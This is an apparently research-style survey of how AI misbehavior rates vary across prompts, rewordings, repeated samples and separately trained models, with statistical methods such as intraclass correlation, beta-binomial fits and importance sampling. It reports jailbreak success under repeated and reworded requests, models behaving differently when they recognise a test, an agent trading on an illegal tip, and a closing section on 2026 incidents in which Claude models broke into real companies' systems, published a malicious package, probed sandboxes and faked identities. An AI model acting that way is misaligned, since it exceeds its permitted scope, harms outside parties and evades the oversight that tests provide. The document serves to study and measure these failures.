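Five samples per context is a reasonable choice whether ρ is about 0.5 or about 0.1. At 0.5, taking more than five makes the estimates of both ρ and μ worse. At 0.1, failures repeat less often, and taking ten gives a slightly better estimate of ρ but a slightly worse estimate of μ.

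When contexts are hard to create but runs are easy to repeat, Miller's rule is to add samples until the within-context variance divided by K is small compared with the between-context variance. In his example, where rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and taking six cuts it by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many samples are added. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behavior.

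When failures are rare, most repeats go to contexts that never fail. A method that needs fewer runs is to run each context once and repeat only those that failed. A new sample from one of these contexts fails with probability μ + ρ(1 − μ), the same as for a second copy after the first has failed. Suppose 20 of 10,000 contexts fail and the tester runs each of the 20 another ten times. If 60 of the 200 new runs fail, ρ is about 0.3. The 60 excludes the first 20 failures because the tester chose those contexts for having failed.

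### Intraclass correlation for agents

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed reporting the intraclass correlation alongside every agent's accuracy. In October 2025, they ran nearly all their models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64 times per question. Across models and difficulty levels, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search (77 versus 64 percent) but had a lower correlation (0.50 versus 0.74).

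These values measure correct answers and do not show how misbehavior is distributed. Mustahsan and colleagues call a value above 0.75 "good reliability" because the agent then performs consistently on each task. But for misbehavior, such a value means that copies in one context usually fail together.

Their estimates of the correlation fell as they added trials. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two trials per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. They concluded that complex tasks need at least 32 trials. But their formula uses the variance of the observed question averages without subtracting the part due to chance. If the true value is just under 0.30, this bias alone would produce estimates of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30. The pair-based estimator removes the bias, so a tester with enough questions needs far fewer trials.

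A related calculation shows how well a context's measured rate reflects its true rate. The share of the variation in x/K that reflects real differences between contexts is

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

In pattern B, this reliability is 0.8 with five samples per context. At ρ = 0.1, the same level takes 36. A tester who wants to know which contexts are dangerous, and not only how much they differ, may therefore need many more repeats. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) study reliability in this sense, but to compare agents. The second calculates how many runs a tester needs to tell different agent set-ups apart on one task.

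### Hierarchical models

Test results often have several levels, such as wordings within requests and requests within topics, with several models run on all of them. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at all levels simultaneously. In a common version, the log-odds of failure, log(p/(1 − p)), is the sum of an overall average and a normally distributed random term for each level.

Such models pull each context's estimated rate towards the average of similar contexts, most strongly where there are few samples, which statisticians call partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package, built at AISI, for fitting such models to expensive tests with complicated structures. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates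 that could make AI models look different when they were not. In its agent test, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the available data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, gives an example of two tasks with the same average but a different split. A group of models scored about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results on each question were more consistent from run to run than on the logic task, and their scores varied more from question to question.

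Safety researchers also use these statistical models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies a closely related model from educational testing to safe and unsafe replies from 61 language model configurations. This separates how hard a prompt is to handle safely from the general effect of its language.

The variances from these models are not directly comparable with ρ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* fitted one such model to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks and measured every variance in log-odds. On that scale, the conventional value for the chance variation in a single run is π²/3, or about 3.3. If the variance between contexts is also 3.3, contexts account for half of the total, but ρ is only about 0.25 when the average failure rate is 10 percent. To get ρ, testers have to convert the fitted log-odds back to probabilities.

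### Beta-binomial models

A simpler model has only contexts and samples. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that the samples in each context are independent. The number of failures x then has a beta-binomial distribution:

P(x) = C(K, x) · B(x + a, K − x + b) / B(a, b),

where C(K, x) is the number of ways to choose x samples out of K, and B is the beta function. The tester picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). Pattern C is what this formula gives for a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, rounded to whole contexts.

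The fitted model also estimates each context's rate as (a + x)/(a + b + K). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the estimate is 85 percent for a context that failed in all five samples and 1.7 percent for one that never failed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the model to predict what happens when someone repeats a harmful request many times. For N attempts at one request, the chance of at least one harmful reply, averaged over requests, is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]. Under a beta distribution and for large N, this is approximately

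1 − (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The chance that every attempt fails thus shrinks only as a power of N. If every attempt used a freshly drawn request instead, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 1 − (1 − μ)^N, which approaches 1 much faster.

If the rate of harmful replies varies across requests according to a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, ten attempts at one request produce at least one harmful reply 26 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for one attempt at each of ten different requests. The probability rises to only 53 percent with a thousand attempts at one request, and to 76 percent with a million.

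Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. They did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, several ways of rewording the requests, and two automated judges. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took each request's observed rate as exact, was off by 12 points because it gave requests with no success in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding.

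In many of these set-ups, a was below 1 and b below 2, which implies a ρ above 0.25. The wording of a request could change between attempts, so this ρ describes variation across requests rather than exact contexts. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

Predictions for large N depend on how many contexts have very small rates, and μ and ρ give little information about this. If the model never fails in some contexts, the formula will eventually predict too many failures, because it assumes that every rate is above zero. This matters less for smaller N. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, adjusted their predictions with a beta-binomial model, which brought them closer to the success rates over up to ten attempts at mathematics problems.

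### When few or no samples fail

If K samples from one context show no misbehavior, the context's misbehavior rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in K samples is (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate, which is about 3/K for large K.

| Clean samples in one context | Highest rate not ruled out |
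|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even after 10,000 clean samples, the model could still fail 300 times in a million uses of that context.

If all 1,000 runs in 200 contexts are clean, the upper limit on the overall rate μ depends on the split that the tester is trying to measure. If every context has the same rate, μ is below 0.3 percent. If the model either always fails or never fails in a given context, the repeats add no information, and the tester can only conclude that μ is below 1.5 percent. The second limit, about 3/n for n contexts, is the safe one to report because it holds for any distribution of rates.

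A few failures are hardly better for estimating ρ. With two failures in the 1,000 runs, ρ̂ is 0.25 if both occurred in the same context and about zero if they occurred in different contexts.

If the misbehavior depends on a single token, such as the choice between two options, the tester can read p(x) directly from the model's token probabilities, as Miller recommends. For longer outputs, *importance sampling* can make rare failures measurable. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure by the original model's probability of producing that output divided by the altered model's.

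If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, 500 samples from the original would probably contain no example, while 500 from the altered model would contain about 50. Each counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which matches the probability under the original model.

In general, for k outputs y drawn from the altered model in context x,

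p̂(x) = (1/k) Σ h(y) · P_original(y | x) / P_altered(y | x),

where h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every output that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Both steps also keep the weights from varying too much. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

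The saving is smaller than in the one-reply example because real failures take many forms with different weights. If the altered model almost never produces one of these forms, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high. The tester also needs both models' token probabilities, which companies often don't give outsiders. To estimate ρ from such data, the tester should multiply weighted results only from different samples, for the same reason the basic estimator does.

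### Errors in grading

An automated grader, usually another language model, decides whether each sample counts as a failure. If it wrongly flags a share f of acceptable samples and misses a share g of real failures, at random, the measured rate in a context with true failure rate p is f + (1 − f − g)p. This multiplies the between-context variance by (1 − f − g)², so random grading errors make failures look more random than they are.

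Grading mistakes can have a large effect. If f and g are both 5 percent, the all-or-nothing model with μ = 0.1 has a measured rate of 14 percent and a measured ρ of 0.61. With μ = 0.01, the measured rate is 5.9 percent and the measured ρ is only 0.14, because most of the recorded failures are grading mistakes.

Consistent grader errors can have the opposite effect. If a model never misbehaves but the grader flags every reply in a tenth of contexts, the results look the same as those of the all-or-nothing model.

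In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies to 400 harmful requests with 12 grading prompts that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the prompts. Across all six models tested, the wording moved the rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment. Zhang does not know which prompt was most accurate, but the effect of wording depends on the type of request, so it could create false differences between contexts.

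Human labels can help correct for this. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework for assessing graders while answering the main research question. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a package that uses human labels to correct automated scores and does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 labels. For rare misbehavior, 15 randomly chosen samples would probably contain no failures, so it is better for people to check every flagged sample and a random selection of the rest. The corrections also have to allow for error rates that differ between kinds of context, or the false between-context variance will remain.

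### Samples that are not independent

If a server returns a stored reply or reuses a random seed, two samples may be copies of each other. If a share d of the pairs in each context are copies, the measured ρ is d + (1 − d)ρ. With 10 percent of pairs duplicated, the constant-rate model would appear to have a ρ of 0.1, although its true ρ is 0. Wang noticed that one set of Llama results was more deterministic than expected and suspected faulty settings.

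Agents can also affect each other's runs through leftover files or shared accounts, and a service outage can affect several runs at once. If a tester runs all five samples of a context during an outage, all five may fail for a reason unrelated to the context. Starting each run in a clean environment and running the samples in random order avoids most of these problems.

Some runs end before the model has a chance to misbehave. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns that an agent may finish a run without genuinely attempting the task, and it analyzes such runs separately. A safety test would count these runs as good behavior. If a fifth of runs end this way at random, the all-or-nothing model's measured rate falls from 10 to 8 percent, and its ρ falls from 1 to 0.78.

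### Contexts that do not represent deployment

Tests often contain a larger share of risky contexts than real use does. If testers know how much larger, they can correct for it by weighting each context by its share of real use when they average x/K and the pair shares. For example, half of a test's contexts might come from a risky type with a 50 percent failure rate, and the other half from ordinary use with a 0.1 percent rate. In the test, μ is 25 percent and ρ is 0.33. If the risky type makes up only 1 percent of real use, the weighted μ is 0.6 percent and the weighted ρ is 0.41.

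Weighting cannot make up for contexts that are missing from the sample. If a model always fails in one context in a thousand and fails in 0.1 percent of samples in every other context, its ρ is 0.5. But a test of 200 random contexts has an 82 percent chance of including none where the model always fails, and the true ρ among the other contexts is 0. The calculated margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it reflects only the variation among the contexts that the tester drew.

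### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can distort ρ in either direction. The model may recognize obviously artificial scenarios every time. Its misbehavior rate in those scenarios then drops to zero, and the difference from more realistic scenarios looks like an effect of subject matter. If recognition varies from run to run, a consistent tendency looks random. For example, if the all-or-nothing model recognizes the test in half of its runs and behaves well in those runs, its measured rate is 5 percent and its ρ is 0.47.

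More repeats will not correct this, since every repeat takes place in the same test. Testers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test and report the failure rate separately for runs with and without those signs, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can also resample from contexts recorded in real use. For an agent, they then have to simulate the tools it calls, and a poor simulation may reveal the test.

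## How rates vary across prompts and rewordings

Several groups have measured how often models fail on individual prompts, mainly by sending harmful requests to small open models many times and counting a sample as a failure if the model helps. Most rates are close to zero but not equal to it, a few are high, and changing a few words can move a request from one group to the other. This pattern doesn't exactly fit either of two simple explanations. If failures were mostly random, a model would fail at about the same rate on every prompt of a given kind. If the context mostly determined the outcome, the rates would cluster near 0 and 1.

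### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues took the most samples per request. They sent the 313 harmful requests from the first section's example to Llama-3.1-8B and four other open models, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature one |
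|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This rules out a rate of exactly zero on most requests for the first three models, but not for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, because most requests to those two got no harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

Grading errors probably explain only part of these results. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 7,400 would produce the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on its own, but it would also have flagged about 74 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model, its errors can account for at most 18 percent of requests.

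A rate above zero can still be tiny, and most failures may come from a few requests. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent within 100 samples. The two invented distributions below both fit this figure and the 74 percent.

| Distribution of rates | μ | Failures from the riskiest 1.6% of requests | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 620 for 74% of requests, 0 for the rest | 0.12% | 2% | 0.0004 |
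| 1 in 2 for 1.6% of requests, 1 in 750 for 72.4%, 0 for the rest | 0.90% | 89% | 0.44 |

Under the first distribution, two copies of the model given the same request almost never both fail. Under the second, nearly 90% of failures come from five of the 313 requests, and a second copy given one of those five fails half the time. The share of requests with at least one failure doesn't distinguish these distributions, because it counts a request once whether the model fails on it once or 5,000 times.

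The temperature-zero column fits the second distribution better. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five requests when it always picked the most probable token, so it probably gives harmful answers to those five fairly often at temperature one. Angell and colleagues print numerical rates for only a few requests and show the rest in plots, so the published numbers are not enough to calculate ρ.

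The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with more samples it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did. Llama seems to have fewer requests that produce harmful answers at moderate rates and more that produce them at very low rates.

Jailbreak attempts show a similar pattern. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly all 100 attempts, while many others succeeded rarely or never. A single beta distribution could not fit both groups.

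### Requests with mixed verdicts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) took fewer samples but covered 876 harmful requests. Each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every request 20 times, five times each at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests had answers with different labels.

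If partial help counts as a failure, the four models failed in 7.5 to 21.5 percent of runs, and on average 17.8 percent of requests produced both failures and refusals. If each model had failed at its own average rate on every request, about 94 percent of requests would have produced both, so failure rates must differ greatly between requests.

Larsen's averages are detailed enough to put limits on ρ. For each request, let m be the share of the 20 verdicts that went against the majority. The average of m is 0.032. The estimated within-context variance for a request is

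(20/19) × m(1 − m),

where 20/19 corrects for the small number of samples. Since m is never above one half, m(1 − m) is at least m/2, so its average is at least 0.016. And since m is zero for all but 17.8 percent of requests, the average of m² is at least 0.032²/0.178 = 0.0058, so the average of m(1 − m) is at most 0.026. After the correction, the within-context variance lies between 0.017 and 0.028.

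The models' refusal rates give an average total variance of 0.139. ρ is therefore between

1 − 0.028/0.139 = 0.80 and 1 − 0.017/0.139 = 0.88.

If only full help counts as a failure, the same steps give roughly 0.65 to 0.78.

These values mix four temperatures, and the lower temperatures raise ρ. At temperature one, an average of 5.8 percent of a request's five verdicts disagreed with the majority, so the within-context variance is at most 0.058. If the overall failure rate at temperature one was similar to the rate at the other temperatures, ρ was still at least 0.58.

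Using a different judge, Larsen also reports that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gives the same verdict as the majority of all 20 runs 92.5 percent of the time. Larsen reasonably takes this as a sign that single runs are unreliable, but it reveals little about how the variance splits between requests and samples. A model that failed in 7.5 percent of samples on every request would also agree with its majority 92.5 percent of the time, and its ρ would be 0.

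The randomness varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, compared with 22 percent of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. A test of copyright requests alone would probably give a much lower ρ than a test of the whole set.

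The judge added some randomness. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature zero, but for nine of these requests the judge gave those identical answers different labels. This error lowers the measured ρ, so the true values may be slightly higher.

In 454 of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one run gave full help. In half of those, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average, which corresponds to a rate of one half or more. These rates are much higher than those Angell and colleagues found, but 20 runs can hardly detect a rate of one in 1,000, so many of the requests that Larsen's models always refused may have similarly small rates. Together, the two studies suggest a distribution like the second one in the table above, with a few requests at high rates and a large number at very low ones.

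### Changing the words

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. They did not ask it to make the requests more persuasive or to disguise them. They estimated the rate for every version by importance sampling. The table gives their results for two randomly chosen requests.

| Request | Model | Rate with original wording | Highest rate among 25 rewordings |
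|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The smallest estimates are very rough because importance sampling can miss some forms of failure, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. For each of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 ordinary samples with the original wording and 100 with the rewording that had the highest estimated rate. The rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

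This shows how widely the rates of near-equivalent requests can differ, but because it compares one wording with the worst of 25, it doesn't show that rewording a request makes it riskier on average. Some of the difference may also come from changes in meaning, since several of the published rewordings leave out part of the original request.

The judge may also contribute, because it reads the request along with the answer, so rewording the request changes the judge's prompt. In Zhang's experiment with judges, surface rewording of the grading instructions alone moved a model's measured rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. A shift of that size could matter for a rate of 20 percent, but it seems unlikely to turn a rate of one in a million into one in four.

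Wording also affects how models act as agents. In one experiment, researchers wrote 36 variants of a scenario in which a model manages a stock portfolio and receives an illegal tip. They ran each of seven models 300 times per variant at temperature 0.7. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic consistently refused to trade on the tip. The other four did not, and Llama-3.3-70B's highest and lowest rates of illegal trading across the variants were 88.7 percentage points apart. Rates differed far less between repeated batches of 300 runs with unchanged wording. Even the employer's name had an effect. Llama broke the law in 88 percent of runs at "Phoenix Asset Management" and 43 percent at "Meridian Partners".

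A wide range of rates can come with a large or a small ρ. In an equal mix of the two most extreme variants for Llama, ρ is at least 0.79. In an equal mix of four company names, whose rates were 43, 53, 77 and 88 percent, the between-context variance is 0.033 and the total variance is 0.226, so ρ is only 0.15. Chance accounts for most of the variation in this mix because, under every name, the model often trades on the tip and often does not.

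Some tests have found weaker effects. In mid-2026, a small project tried 26 variations of seven prompts on 14 models to measure dishonesty, attempts at persuasion, and flattery. For nearly every model, flattery changed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt, but the results for dishonesty and persuasion were less clear. No type of variation had a consistent effect across tests. The clearest result was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased flattery. With only four runs per variation, the project could easily have missed moderate effects.

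*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded questions about what to deal with first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. Each model answered every version four times, and the models' average choices did not shift reliably. However, large changes on individual questions could still cancel out in the average.

### Pooling the wordings of a request

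As the first section showed, ρ depends on whether testers count each wording as its own context. To calculate the effect, split the total variance μ(1 − μ) into differences between requests (V_request), differences between wordings of one request (V_wording), and chance between samples with identical wording (V_chance). If every exact wording is a separate context,

ρ = (V_request + V_wording) / (μ(1 − μ)).

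If testers instead treat the whole request as one context and pick a wording at random for each run,

ρ = V_request / (μ(1 − μ)).

Pooling the wordings therefore moves V_wording from the context's share to chance's share, although the model has not changed.

For the second request in the table of rewordings, only the highest of Llama-3.1-8B's rates across the 25 wordings is published, and it is 0.28. If the rate is zero with the other 24 wordings, the average rate for the request is 1.12 percent. When each exact wording is a separate context, the between-context variance is 0.28²/25 − 0.0112² = 0.0030 and the total variance is 0.0111, so ρ is 0.27. Pooling the 25 wordings into one context reduces the between-context variance to zero.

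Each answer is useful for a different kind of deployment. Suppose 10,000 people make this request and each independently picks one of the 25 wordings. The expected number of failures is 112, and the actual number will usually be between 90 and 135, the same as for a model that fails in 1.12 percent of samples on every wording. An operator who tracks only the number of failures per day would see what looks like pure chance.

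Suppose a program picks one of the 25 wordings at random and sends it to all 10,000 copies. The expected number of failures is still 112, but there is a 96 percent chance of no failures and a 4 percent chance of about 2,800. If one copy fails, each other copy has a 28 percent chance of failing too, compared with 1.12 percent if each copy got its own random wording.

Failures among ordinary users can therefore be nearly independent even if misbehavior rates depend strongly on wording. Wording matters more when software writes the prompts, for example when a company fills in the same template for every customer or an agent sends identical instructions to thousands of other agents. The same applies to system prompts, which also changed models' choices in Jones and colleagues' forecasting experiments.

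Rewording the request is also an easy way to change the context before a retry. If a copy fails on this request, rerunning the same text fails 28 percent of the time, while a randomly chosen rewording fails 1.12 percent of the time. Rewording helps only if the wording, not the request itself, caused the failure.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five wordings each of 115 requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, the five answers were all safe for 53.24 percent of requests and all unsafe for 21.39 percent. The remaining 25.37 percent got a mix of safe and unsafe answers.

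Two randomly chosen answers from a mixed set disagree 40 percent of the time if the set splits four to one, and 60 percent if it splits three to two. The variance within requests is half the average rate of disagreement, so it lies between 0.2 × 0.2537 = 0.051 and 0.3 × 0.2537 = 0.076. The total variance also depends on how the mixed sets split, and lies between 0.19 and 0.24. Across the possible splits, the pooled ρ ranges from about 0.65 to 0.79.

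At most about a third of the variation comes from wording and chance together. Each wording got only one answer, so the two can't be separated, but treating each wording as its own context could only raise ρ. However, the calculation combines 20 models, some safer than others, which makes ρ higher than it would be for a typical single model.

### Separately trained models

Copies of a model have the same misbehavior rate in a given context, but separately trained models can have different rates, even if their developers use the same data and methods. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters.

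Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of one billion parameters that had been pretrained to predict text, three on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Chang and colleagues then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature one. The rate for a prompt was the share of coherent answers that an automated judge did not classify as refusals.

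For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their rates across prompts and corrected it for the noise of having only 20 samples. This is different from ρ, which is the correlation between single runs. To get from one to the other, let r be the correlation between the rates of models A and B. The covariance between one run of each on the same prompt is the covariance of their rates, and dividing by the standard deviations of single runs gives

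r × √(ρ_A × ρ_B).

An estimate of ρ for these models comes from a check in the paper's appendix. For twelve models trained on the main dataset, the reliability of the 20-sample rates was between 0.935 and 0.953. Solving the previous section's reliability formula for ρ gives

ρ = R / (K − (K − 1)R),

where R is the reliability and K is 20. The result is 0.42 to 0.50. The last column of the table uses 0.46 for every model.

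| What the two models share | Correlation between rates | Correlation between single runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | 1 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining run, but not the order of safety training | 0.984 | 0.45 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.37 |
| Neither pretraining data nor run | 0.779 | 0.36 |

Chang and colleagues emphasize the drop from 0.984 to 0.811. Changing the pretraining run affects which jailbreaks work much more than changing the dataset used after it. They also compared 91 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts that attackers wrap around a request. The same template worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs that shared just the dataset.

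As the last column shows, using a separately trained model as a backup instead of a second copy of the same model lowers the correlation between failures only from 0.46 to 0.37. If each model fails on half of all runs, two copies fail together on 36.5 percent of runs, and two separately trained models on about 34 percent. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 25 percent.

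The correlation stays high partly because the prompts range from weak attacks to very strong ones. Almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and complies with the strongest templates. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request on 1,212 prompts that combined known templates with known requests. The gap between model pairs that shared a pretraining run and those that shared only data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A separately trained backup would therefore help more against failures that depend on a particular combination of template and request than against a template that works on nearly everything.

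Pretraining a model again with the same data, code and seed does not reproduce exactly the same failures. The researchers did this twice for one model, and the three versions' misbehavior rates had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than with a new seed. Small differences in how the chips carried out the arithmetic were enough to change the result of training. Copies of the finished weights share failures most strongly, and a developer who retrains a model from scratch gets a partly different set of contexts in which it misbehaves.

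The judge in this study often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 percent, and a check against human labels lowered this to 27.8 percent. If the judge repeatedly mislabels the same kind of refusal, the errors raise both ρ and the agreement between models. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Under these labels, pairs of models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely than pairs that shared only data. The difference in uncorrected correlations was 0.156, compared with 0.203 under the judge's labels for the same answers.

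## What the 2026 Claude security-test incidents show

Most of the repeated sampling described so far used single answers or short simulated jobs. Agents can now work for a day or more, and when one does serious harm, it is hard to know whether it would do the same in a second run. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more incoherent over longer runs, which suggests that it often would not. Anthropic faced this question in 2026, after several of its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. It investigated by rerunning the models from points inside the recorded runs.

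In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth and analyzed the first three in depth. The four incidents involve seven runs and four models. In each run, a Claude model worked on a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

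Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information it was looking for, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its test, and took user data from it. Four separate runs did this to the same company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, and the model then broke into an unrelated company's system, stopping when it recognized that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and broke into a third party's machine when the quit command did not work.

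### Six failures in 141,006 runs

The July incidents were found in a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended in a break-in. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of the chance of a break-in if one of these tests were run again. The review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say in how many it did. Claude had no opportunity or reason to attack an outsider in runs where it stayed offline or found the hidden information where the designers had put it, but those runs are still included in the rate.

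In three of the four incidents, the model had also lost its intended target or spent a long time attacking it without success. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that agents often look for another way to finish a task when the target is offline, and it asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution, so a low failure rate in those tests was weak evidence of how the model would behave in this situation.

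Searching more transcripts can make the rate arbitrarily low. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is a rate of one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no model had changed.

The number of times Opus 4.7 took the test with the similarly named company would be much more useful, but Anthropic has not published it. Four failures in four runs would mean the context nearly always produces the attack, while four in 400 would mean a rate of 1 percent.

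Even without that number, the fact that four of the six failures came from one test is informative. If the 141,006 runs consisted of 141 tests with about 1,000 runs each, and every run had the same chance of failure, the probability that at least four of six failures would fall in the same test would be about one in 190,000. The test clearly differed from most others, at least in that its fictional company had the same name as a real one.

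However, the four runs may not have been independent. The model found accounts in the company's system with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. In one run, Opus 4.7 raised the possibility that the exercise's designer had added one of the users to the database as the answer. Traces of one attack could have made the company look more like part of the exercise to the model in the next run.

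### Recreating the situation

Anthropic measured how often models fail in situations of this kind by building simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. An automated auditor ran the environment and tried to draw out misbehavior. A run counted as a failure if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 failed in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 failed in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

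Mythos 5's rate in these exercises is about 19,000 times the rate in the July review. Both rates can be correct if situations like these exercises are rare. If one context in 10,000 resembles them, and a model fails in 82 percent of samples there and never elsewhere, μ is 0.008 percent but ρ is about 0.82.

The auditor improvised, so the context varied across those 150 runs. The 82 percent could therefore reflect an 82 percent failure rate in every variant, or certain failure in most of them. Either way, two copies of Mythos 5 given the same variant would, averaged over the variants, both fail at least 67 percent of the time (0.82²).

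Mythos 5's failure rate also depended on the kind of task. The model tried to probe or break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it runs in) in 59 percent of runs on a set of coding jobs that it could not finish any other way. A third scenario simulated parts of an incident at OpenAI in which agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined that incident. Mythos 5 never carried out the simulated attack. In an equal mix of the three scenarios, its ρ would be at least 0.48, though each scenario counts a different action as failure.

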